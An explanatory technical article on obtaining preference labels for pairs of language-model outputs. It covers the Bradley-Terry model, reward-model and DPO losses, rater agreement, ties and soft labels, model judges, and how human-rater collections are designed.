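# Obtaining preference labels for pairs of model outputs: human raters, model judges and attention signals

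## What a preference label is and how training uses it

A preference label records which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models collect these labels because much of what they want from a model, such as clarity, tact or the right amount of detail, can't be calculated with a formula or checked against an answer key, but a person can usually choose between two answers. Training on these choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although many teams now get some or all of the choices from other models.

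For example, given the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?", the policy (the model being trained) produces two outputs, which form a preference pair. One is "About six minutes once the water boils, then cold water to stop the cooking." The other is "Times vary a lot, but twelve minutes suits most people." A rater (a person who labels pairs) marks the six-minute answer as better, and the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output.

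The label holds no other information, such as a reason or a score, and "chosen" means only better than the alternative. The twelve-minute answer would have been chosen over one that recommended forty minutes. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that a model can learn from a label even when every output in the comparison is wrong.

Many interfaces also let raters record a tie or how strongly they prefer one output. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no middle, so that the rater has to choose. Training commonly discards the extra detail and keeps the binary choice, but the finer scale may still help raters. Cohere's raters use five options to compare rival models, for evaluation and not for training. *Command A* (2025), the company's report on its model of that name, found that merging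 "much better" with "slightly better" did not change the ranking of models, but that the distinction helped raters feel confident in their answers.

### Why compare instead of score

Asking raters to compare two answers removes differences in how they use a scoring scale. A generous rater may give the six-minute answer 9 out of 10 and a strict one may give it 6, though both would rank it above the twelve-minute answer.

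In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave this as their main reason for using comparisons. Earlier systems had learned goals from human comparisons on small problems, and this team from OpenAI and DeepMind extended the method to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. With 700 of these choices, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers found it "much easier" for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. They also tested both kinds of label with a program in place of the human. Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games.

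More recent studies also found comparisons more consistent than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both by scoring them and by comparing them. On all five dimensions studied, their comparisons agreed more closely on average than their scores did. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants judged how well captions fit images, and their comparisons were both faster and more consistent than their ratings. These studies used paintings and captions rather than chatbot answers, so they support the point by analogy.

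However, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as evaluators, argues that putting two outputs side by side amplifies small differences in tone or style that ought not to matter. Consistent labels are less useful if they consistently reflect those differences. Comparisons can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which cannot happen when each output gets a single score.

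### The Bradley-Terry model

The mathematics of paired comparison comes from psychology. In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* took a way of measuring sensations, such as the heaviness of weights, and applied it to judgments of quality, such as the excellence of specimens on an educational scale. Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* summarises the law as relating the psychological separation of two stimuli to the probability that an observer tells them apart correctly on a single occasion. This probability rises as the separation grows.

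Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that language-model training now uses in 1952. It gives each output a hidden quality $r$ and assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring output A to output B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference $r_A-r_B$ matters. Add the same amount to both qualities and nothing changes, so two dreadful answers can be exactly as hard to order as two excellent ones. The size of that difference is the quality gap.

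With a gap of 0.2, $e^{-0.2}$ is about 0.82, so the chance of preferring the better output is 1/1.82, or 55 percent, which is barely better than a coin flip. The chance rises to 73 percent at a gap of 1 and 95 percent at a gap of 3. Labellers therefore get 45 in 100 labels wrong at a gap of 0.2 and 5 in 100 wrong at a gap of 3.

The model's single scale of quality cannot represent circular preferences. The model also implies that mistakes vanish as the gap in quality grows, but people misread and misclick on easy pairs too. To account for such errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the human answers at random. Under that assumption, the probability of a correct label never rises above 95 percent, and at a gap of 3 it is about 91 percent instead of 95.

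### Two ways to train on labels

The older route fits a reward model, a network that gives a single output a numerical score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that produces one number. Training then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen output ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one. $D$ is the dataset of labelled pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it, $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, $\phi$ is the set of the model's adjustable parameters, and log is the natural logarithm. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the label the labeller gave. If the reward model scores the six-minute egg answer 1 point above the twelve-minute one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the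 scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the six-minute answer scores 1 point lower, it is 1.31.

Once the reward model fits the labels, it replaces the labeller. The policy generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its score minus a penalty for diverging from the initial model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal of high reward with a penalty for drift. For any reward function $r$, the policy that best meets that goal has a known form:

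$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces output $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model (normally the policy before this stage of training), $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Write $\rho(x,y)$ for the ratio of two probabilities: the policy's probability of producing output $y$, divided by the reference model's. Solve for the reward and the result is

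$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\rho(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. So the term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

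Here $\rho_\theta$ is the same ratio for the policy being trained, and $\theta$ stands for that policy's adjustable parameters. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. Each step raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, and the step is largest where the policy's implied rewards contradict the label.

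*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts four models in memory for the reinforcement learning route and two for DPO. It also reports that a separate reward model can smooth over some wrong labels, while DPO fits the policy directly to the pairs and is more sensitive to noise.

### Where the pairs come from

Both losses require pairs of outputs. The standard procedure, which Rafailov and colleagues describe, is to sample two outputs from one policy for the same prompt. If the two samples are independent, they form a random pair, and the labels then concern the kind of text that the policy actually writes. Lambert calls such data "on-policy" and reports that practitioners assume it is the best kind, though he concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". A drawback is that two samples from one model are often close in quality.

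The outputs can also come from a pool of different models, as they do in several popular public datasets. UltraFeedback, for example, pairs the highest-rated output for each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. A pool that mixes strong and weak models can supply pairs with wider gaps in quality, but some of its text will be very unlike the policy's own.

A third practice samples more than two outputs from one policy, scores each one, and pairs the best with the worst, so the label comes from the scores rather than a direct comparison. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a reward model for the scores and cites earlier work in which five samples per prompt were enough for significant gains. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which a judge model scored four outputs per prompt. For helpfulness data, the developers kept a pair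 only if the best output scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one output was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the policy would not simply learn to write at a different length.

Preference pairs can also include outputs between the highest and lowest reward. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picks outputs at seven reward levels for each prompt, forms all 21 possible pairings of levels, and trains a separate policy on each.

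### Agreement, reliability and validity

The simplest check on a set of labels is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two labellers give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ the rate to expect by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Say two labellers agree on 70 percent of pairs and each picks the output on the left half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for both picking left plus 0.5 × 0.5 for both picking right, which makes 0.5. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

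The same 70 percent agreement can correspond to very different values of kappa. If both labellers pick the left-hand output 80 percent of the time, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance, and kappa drops to 0.06. If they instead choose among left, right and tie, and use each label equally often, kappa is 0.55. Raw agreement rates are therefore a poor basis for comparing studies with different label sets.

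Low agreement can come from pairs that are close in quality rather than from careless labellers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two people who judge independently and each pick the better output with probability $p$ will agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. That is just over 50 percent at a quality gap of 0.2, 61 percent at a gap of 1 and 91 percent at a gap of 3, so equally skilled labellers can have very different agreement rates if they label different pairs.

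Agreement measures reliability, which is whether labellers match each other, or match themselves when they see the same pair again. Validity is whether the label tracks quality. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) shows how easily the two are confused. Three annotators labelled 100 comparisons, choosing from four possible labels. Kappa for each pair of annotators was between 0.67 and 0.77, and all three gave the same label on 70 items. The paper concludes that the labels are "objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste". The figures show that people can apply the paper's instructions in the same way, which is useful, but clear instructions can still be wrong. The image-caption study handled this better by separately reporting how far its participants agreed with one another and with the dataset's reference ratings, although most chat prompts have no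 such reference.

The distinction matters because labels go wrong in two ways. A random error is a wrong label whose direction does not depend on features of the outputs, such as a slip of the mouse or a nearly arbitrary choice between two close outputs. A systematic error recurs because the labeller favours some feature. Lambert's list of such features includes length, formatting, flattery of the user and the opening words of an output. If a third egg answer, "Six minutes, then cold water", is paired with the original six-minute answer, raters who all prefer longer text will choose the original every time. They will agree perfectly, but their labels will reflect length. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but does not reduce a bias that the raters share.

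Developers can get preference labels in four ways. They can pay people to read both outputs and choose one. They can use a model judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to choose between the two. They can use the model's own attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input, and prefer the output for which more of that weight fell on the relevant part. Or they can choose or construct the pairs so that it is clear from the start which output is better.

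## Why two randomly sampled outputs are hard to tell apart

Two randomly sampled outputs tend to be close in quality because the same network generated both, and they differ only because sampling picks each word partly at random. The Bradley-Terry model provides a way to calculate how close they are in quality and how many wrong labels to expect.

### The arithmetic of a random pair

Suppose a policy answers the egg prompt thousands of times. The answers vary in quality around some average, and their standard deviation, $s$, measures how widely they vary. Now take two of them independently. Neither has an advantage over the other, so the difference in quality is zero on average. The variances add:

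$$\text{Var}(r_A-r_B)=s^2+s^2=2s^2$$

The difference therefore has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. The policy's average quality has dropped out of the calculation.

The share of correct labels also depends on the shape of the distribution. If quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the size of the quality gap, $g$, has the density

$$f(g)=\frac{1}{s\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-g^2/4s^2},\qquad g\ge 0$$

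A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better output with probability $\sigma(g)$. Averaging over all gaps gives the share of correct labels, and the same average gives the rate at which two independent labellers agree:

$$\text{correct}=\int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,f(g)\,dg \qquad\quad \text{agree}=\int_0^\infty \big[\sigma(g)^2+(1-\sigma(g))^2\big]f(g)\,dg$$

Numerical integration gives these values:

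| $s$ | Average gap | Pairs with a gap under 1 | Correct labels | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 99.5% | 57% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 84% | 63% | 55% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 52% | 73% | 64% |

A label is 95 percent likely to be right when the gap is 3. Even when $s$ is 1, only about 3 percent of random pairs have a gap at least that wide, and when $s$ is 0.5, only about 1 in 45,000 do.

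The Bradley-Terry scale includes the labeller's noise, so $s$ depends on the labeller as well as on the outputs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, separate the labeller's noise from the rewards. They divide the difference in reward by a noise scale, and one of their guarantees depends on the ratio of that noise to the spread of rewards. If a cook's judgments of answers about eggs are half as noisy as a novice's, a set of outputs with an $s$ of 0.5 for the novice has an $s$ of 1 for the cook. The cook then gets 73 percent of the labels right, compared with 63 percent for the novice.

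The normal distribution is an approximation. Aouad and colleagues treat possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, and the formula they derive fits their experiments closely, explaining 97 to 99 percent of the variation. They drew 600 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts from a small model and used a much larger reward model as the labeller. But the formula describes how much reward a policy gains from training, so its fit doesn't directly test the distribution for any one prompt. *Finding the Sweet Spot* notes that reward scores are often skewed or clustered.

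Labels can be less accurate than in the table when output quality is clustered. Suppose nine outputs in ten are almost equal in quality and the tenth is 3 points worse. Then $s$ is 0.9, and a normal distribution with that $s$ would give 71 percent correct labels. But only 18 percent of random pairs contain one good output and one bad one. Labellers get about 95 percent of those pairs right and guess on the rest, so 58 percent of all their labels are correct.

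### How to read a reported agreement rate

The table shows that raters who are right 63 percent of the time can have an agreement rate of only 55 percent, which might suggest that they are guessing. Agreement falls below accuracy on close pairs because two raters disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong.

A developer can test whether low agreement comes from the raters or the pairs by giving the same raters some pairs with an obvious gap in quality. If agreement on those pairs rises to 90 percent, the raters are probably competent, and the original pairs were too close.

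Measured agreement also depends on whether ties are counted. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, two model judges agreed on 66 percent of comparisons when a tie counted as a third label, and on 82 percent of the comparisons where neither declared a tie. The study cites a similar difference between people from work published in 2023, with 63 percent agreement when ties were included and 81 percent when they were not.

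Two labellers with the same agreement rate can also differ in usefulness. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all matched people's choices on exactly 60 percent of pairs but disagreed with them on different pairs. The judges' labels produced a much less accurate overall ranking when the disagreements fell mostly on pairs far apart in quality. Disagreements on close pairs harmed the ranking less, because the Bradley-Terry model treats either result on a close pair as nearly equally likely. An agreement rate is therefore more informative if the study reports it separately for close and distant pairs.

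### What repeated labels buy

One remedy is to ask several raters about the same pair and take the majority. If each rater is right with probability $p$, and they err independently, the chance that a majority of $n$ raters is right (for odd $n$) is

$$P_{\text{maj}}=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

When each rater is right 60 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4, a majority of five raters is right 68 percent of the time. Five times the labelling therefore raises accuracy by 8 percentage points. Reaching 95 percent takes about 65 raters.

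Eleven raters are enough for a majority vote to pick the better output 95 percent of the time when the gap between the outputs is 1, but a gap of 0.2 takes about 270. For small gaps, the number of raters needed is roughly 11 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number. Majority voting therefore works best on pairs that are already fairly easy to tell apart.

Majority voting also depends on raters making independent errors. Suppose an answer about cooking eggs gives the wrong time in a confident tone, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to a hesitant but correct one. A majority of five raters then picks the wrong answer 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 65 picks it about 95 percent of the time.

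Asking one model judge many times has the same weakness. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Brocai and Becker show that a consistent error can also look like indecision. They gave six small model judges pairs of excerpts from school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and presented each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, changed its choice on about a fifth of the pairs when the order was swapped. If those changes had been random noise, the judge would have favored each position equally often, but in 97 percent of them it picked whichever text came first. On a second set, of student essays, it almost always picked whichever came second. A developer who ran this judge ten times in a fixed order would mostly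 get the same position error each time, which swapping the order would reveal.

### Evidence that labels get worse as the gap shrinks

The clearest recent comparison is *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which used pairs of generated videos with sound. Each easy pair contained clips from two different models, one of which was substantially better than the other. Each hard pair was a random pair, made by giving one model the same prompt twice with different random seeds. (A pair is hard if its quality gap is so small that labellers often disagree or err.) *VA-Judger* then asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better clip in each pair, and compared its choices with those of human annotators. In separate pilots of 200 pairs each, Gemini matched the annotators on 80 percent of easy pairs and 60 percent of hard pairs.

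With samples of that size, the margin of error is about 6 points on the first figure and 7 on the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the clips in each easy pair also came from different models, so a judge could choose between them by recognizing the look of the weaker model, without weighing quality. Also, 60 percent agreement doesn't mean that Gemini was right 60 percent of the time, because the human labels contain errors too. If Gemini and the annotators were both Bradley-Terry labellers with the same level of noise, 60 percent agreement would imply an $s$ of about 0.8, and each would be right about 69 percent of the time.

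The researchers considered Gemini's choices on hard pairs too unreliable to train on, so they had people label all 9,146 of them. Even after training on this data, their own judge agreed with people less often on hard test pairs (66 percent) than on easy ones (76 percent). The automatic measures they tested, for qualities such as sound and synchronisation, agreed with people on 47 to 56 percent of the same hard pairs.

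An older and much larger dataset shows the same decline for text. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its model of that name, describes raters who had to choose one of two outputs and then say how much better it was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and measured how often each gave the chosen output the higher score:

| Rater's description of the chosen output | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
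|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The overall figures are close to those for "slightly better", although Meta drew each pair from two variants of the model, at varying temperatures, to try to make the outputs differ. Meta also reports that raters agreed with one another more often when the two outputs were distinct.

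Part of this decline would occur even with a perfect reward model, because the test counts a score as correct if it matches the rater's label, and at a gap of 0.2 that label is wrong 45 percent of the time. A model that always picked the better output would score only 55 percent. The same limit applies to any study that marks a judge against single human labels. These results therefore show that comparisons of hard pairs are unreliable, but not how much of the error comes from the judge.

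*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a summarisation dataset in which people had recorded their confidence in each comparison from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B labelled the pairs less accurately where human confidence was lower. The gap between a large reward model's scores for the two outputs also rose with human confidence, so developers can use that gap to estimate difficulty roughly without asking people.

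Brocai and Becker's judges likewise became less consistent on closer pairs. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same answer in both orders for 96 percent of pairs in the quarter with the widest gaps in human ratings, but for only 66 percent in the quarter with the narrowest. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 46 and 9 percent. A judge that gives the same answer in both orders can still be wrong. The researchers chose six small models as judges because larger ones did too well on these texts to show much difference.

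Judgments may be difficult for reasons other than a small gap in quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted a statistical model to ratings of 1,600 summaries by people and by language models. It estimated each summary's quality and the difficulty that remained after accounting for quality. The two groups' quality estimates were moderately correlated, at 0.37. The correlation between the remaining difficulty for people and for model judges with at least 7 billion parameters was only 0.04. The summaries were rated one at a time, so this doesn't contradict the evidence that close pairs are hard for everyone. It suggests that, apart from closeness, people and model judges find different things hard, and that one value of $s$ will not describe both.

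### What makes the spread wider or narrower

Sampling temperature has the most direct effect. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, divides the scores by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, the model keeps writing the same answer and $s$ falls to zero. Higher temperatures give more varied outputs, but beyond some point much of the extra variety consists of mistakes. Pairs sampled at such temperatures are easier to label, but in many of them the output is rejected for an error that the policy seldom makes at its normal temperature.

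Training also tends to narrow the spread. Once a policy has learned to avoid bad egg answers, its pairs no longer contain an obviously worse one. An answer about soft yolks can only get so good, and when most outputs are near that limit, they can't differ much. The narrowing isn't mathematically necessary, because if quality under the reference model were exactly normal, the formula for the best policy in the previous section would raise the average and leave $s$ unchanged. Meta's results for Llama 2 suggest that narrowing does happen, though the evidence is indirect because Meta measured the highest reward in each batch and did not report $s$. After reinforcement learning, the best temperature for finding a high-scoring output among 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3, and Meta concluded that developers need to keep readjusting the temperature as training proceeds. If the narrowing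 is general, labels become less accurate as the policy improves, even if the labellers work just as hard.

How much two outputs can differ depends on the type of task. If a mathematics question has one right answer and the policy finds it with probability $q$, the chance that a random pair contains one right and one wrong answer is $2q(1-q)$. That is 50 percent when the policy is right half the time, but under 10 percent when it is right 95 percent or 5 percent of the time. Pairs of answers to very easy or very hard questions are therefore usually hard to tell apart. Brocai and Becker similarly conclude that test designers should choose prompts for the spread of responses they produce, not for their difficulty.

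Two outputs for an open-ended prompt rarely differ clearly in quality. Two competent birthday messages may differ in warmth, length and rhythm, but each difference may change a rating by only a fraction of a point. Labellers may also miss a large difference in quality if they can't check the answers. For example, a mathematician would rate a long proof much lower for a wrong step, but a reader who can't spot the error may find it as impressive as a correct proof.

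### Three reasons for a split vote

When raters divide evenly over a pair, the outputs may be equal in quality. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim et al., 2023) gives an example from a task where models had to write a sentence using the words "jump", "pool" and "swimsuit". One model wrote about a girl in a swimsuit jumping into a pool, and another wrote that jumping in without a swimsuit is a bad idea. Both sentences do what the prompt asked. The choice is easy in another pair, for "kitchen", "sit" and "table", because one model had a man sitting at a table and the other had the kitchen sitting there.

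The outputs may also differ in a way that the raters don't notice. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), a statistics paper, gives two causes of a tie: the objects don't differ, or the judge can't perceive the difference.

Raters can also see a difference clearly but prefer different outputs. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) simulates users who each prefer a particular speed from the same robot. If shown a fast clip and a slow one, such users would disagree, and each label would be correct for the user who gave it. Chatbot users might disagree in the same way about a blunt answer and a gentle one. The Bradley-Terry model uses a single quality scale for everyone, so it represents this disagreement as a quality gap near zero, just as it would for two equally good answers.

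Showing raters the same pair twice can help reveal whether they disagree because their tastes differ or because they see no difference between the outputs. Suppose half of the raters want blunt answers, half want gentle ones, and each follows their own taste 95 percent of the time. Two randomly chosen raters then agree only about half the time, but a rater who sees the same pair again gives the same answer about 90 percent of the time. If the outputs are equal, or raters don't notice the difference, they should disagree with themselves about as often as with one another, unless they fall back on a habit such as choosing the longer output. Giving the pair to an expert, or allowing more time, can then show whether there was a difference that raters missed.

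If the two outputs are equally good, the pair should be labelled a tie or left unlabelled. If labellers missed a difference, the pair needs a better-informed labeller. If labellers disagree because their values differ, someone has to decide whose preferences the policy should follow, and using a majority vote settles this without discussion. Few datasets contain the repeated labels needed to tell these cases apart. Brocai and Becker report that they know of no systematic study of how well disagreement among annotators tracks the size of the gap between outputs.

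### Ties and soft labels

When an interface forces a choice, raters who see no difference between two outputs have to guess. Their labels are random at best, and if they choose by length or position instead, the errors become systematic. The dataset records these guesses in the same form as clear preferences.

Meta's raters had no way to declare a tie, but the strength they recorded did enter the training of the reward model. Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference between the two scores:

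$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-m\big)$$

Here $r_w$ is the score of the chosen output, $r_l$ is the score of the rejected one, and the margin $m$ is larger for pairs that the rater marked as more distinct. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 with no margin and 1.31 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the scores of distinct pairs further apart. Meta found that the margin improved the helpfulness model mainly on pairs that were easier to separate.

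Allowing ties requires a change to the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns them no probability. Write $d$ for $r_A-r_B$. In the version that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(A \text{ wins})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(B \text{ wins})=\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's version of 1970 uses a parameter $\nu$ instead:

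$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu e^{-d/2}}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}$$

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets $\alpha$ to about 1.1 and $\nu$ to 1, so that two outputs with equal scores tie half the time under either version. For a pair marked as a tie, the loss is the negative logarithm of the tie's probability. Under Rao and Kupper's version, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 2.17 when they differ by 3, so training on a tie moves the scores closer together.

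A tie option makes the remaining labels more accurate under Rao and Kupper's version but not under Davidson's. At a gap of 1, an ordinary forced choice is right 73 percent of the time. Under Rao and Kupper's version, 42 percent of labels at that gap are ties and 81 percent of the others are right. Under Davidson's version, 47 percent are ties, and 73 percent of the others are still right because the odds between the two outputs don't change.

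Some model judges seem to reserve their choices for clearer cases. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare passages of known relevance to a search query. The models declared more ties as the passages became closer in relevance, and when they did choose, even the weakest model was right more than 85 percent of the time. The evidence from people is less encouraging. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared answers from two policies and marked 39 of 96 comparisons as equally good. On the other 57, their choices matched a model-based measure of correctness 72 percent of the time, with a confidence interval from 59 to 82 percent. The measure may be wrong, so the annotators didn't necessarily err when they disagreed with it.

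Ties are still useful in training if the loss treats them as ties. Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from one model and scored them against a reference translation. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, lowered translation quality, and the same happened in a summarisation task. Quality did not fall when they replaced Bradley-Terry with either of the tie models. An automatic score or a trained model identified the ties, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles ties that people declare.

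A soft label replaces the choice with a probability. If $t$ is the probability that A is better, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[t\log\sigma(d)+(1-t)\log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

This loss is smallest when $d=\log\frac{t}{1-t}$. A soft label of 0.6 therefore trains the scores toward a difference of 0.41, and a label of 0.5, which can record a tie, trains them toward a difference of 0. An ordinary label sets $t$ to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, even if the rater barely preferred the chosen output.

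It is hard to find a trustworthy value for $t$. The obvious candidate is the share of raters who chose A. Boubdir and colleagues averaged the votes of up to ten annotators this way, and declared a tie when the averages for the two outputs fell within 0.1 or 0.2 of each other, depending on the models compared. But small panels are noisy. Five raters guessing independently between two equal outputs will split 4–1 or 5–0 about 38 percent of the time.

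A model judge can supply a probability without extra work, but that probability may carry little information about whether the judge is right. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, the average confidence of Gemma, a Google model, on one test set was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. Used as soft labels, these correspond to score differences of 3.8 and 3.3, so training would treat the judge's errors as almost as certain as its correct answers. A judge may also overestimate the gap between two outputs. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a model judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples. The two largely agreed on the order, but the judge reported a gap 2.8 times as wide. With only one rater, the study could not establish which was closer to the truth.

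## The case for human raters

Developers collect preference labels so that a model will give people the answers they want. A person's choice between two outputs is direct evidence of what people want, while a model judge's choice is a prediction of it. If a judge and a large panel of readers disagree about which of two birthday messages is warmer, it makes little sense to call the readers wrong. On this view, developers have to check every substitute for human raters against the choices of human raters.

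Researchers who replace human raters with models usually still treat human labels as the standard. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues built simulated raters from language models, then paid people to label outputs so that they could measure how well the simulation matched human raters. *SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, used Google's Gemma as a judge and hired three people per pair to check its choices on 50 prompts.

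In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai et al. (2022) at Anthropic expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into rules. The argument is weaker where an answer is simply right or wrong, because raters' preferences don't determine which answer is correct. It also depends on raters wanting what users want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI's report on InstructGPT, notes that its raters judged answers to other people's prompts and could misread what those people intended.

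### How a collection works

Researchers often label some pairs themselves before they hire many raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They first compared many summaries themselves, then discussed disagreements with a few hired raters, and then drafted instructions for a larger group.

Dubois and colleagues' collection is a good example to study in detail because they published their guidelines and used random pairs, sampled at a temperature of 1. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Five student researchers labelled the same set of pairs, and the team built a qualification test from 25 pairs on which most of the five agreed. Of 34 candidates, the team kept the 16 who matched the researchers on more than 70 percent of the questions.

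To pass, a candidate needed at least 18 matches out of 25. Someone guessing at random would pass about 2 percent of the time, so the test is good at excluding people who don't read the outputs. It is less reliable for people who do read them, since a candidate who would match the researchers on 75 percent of a very long test would fail this one about 27 percent of the time. The test also selects for people who share the tastes of five students.

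Other teams chose raters for different qualities. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors using a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. Bai and colleagues chose raters mainly by how well they wrote to the chatbot, guessing that people who held interesting conversations would also judge well.

Raters then need written criteria. Under the AlpacaFarm guidelines, raters considered whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they liked better, but decided for themselves how to weigh these questions. A rater could therefore reasonably choose either a friendly answer about cooking an egg that got the time slightly wrong or a curt one that got it right. Stiennon and colleagues gave more direction by listing six qualities of a good summary, starting with whether it captures the essence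 of the post and ending with style, and telling raters to give more weight to those near the top.

Raters should not know which model wrote which output, and the order should be random. Otherwise, raters who favor one model or one position will bias the labels. The *SHARD* researchers hid the models' identities, and Boubdir and colleagues randomly assigned each output to position A or B. Developers can also check for position bias afterwards. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, with labels from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The average label was −0.003, so raters as a group hardly favored either position, although individual raters could have had opposite biases that canceled out.

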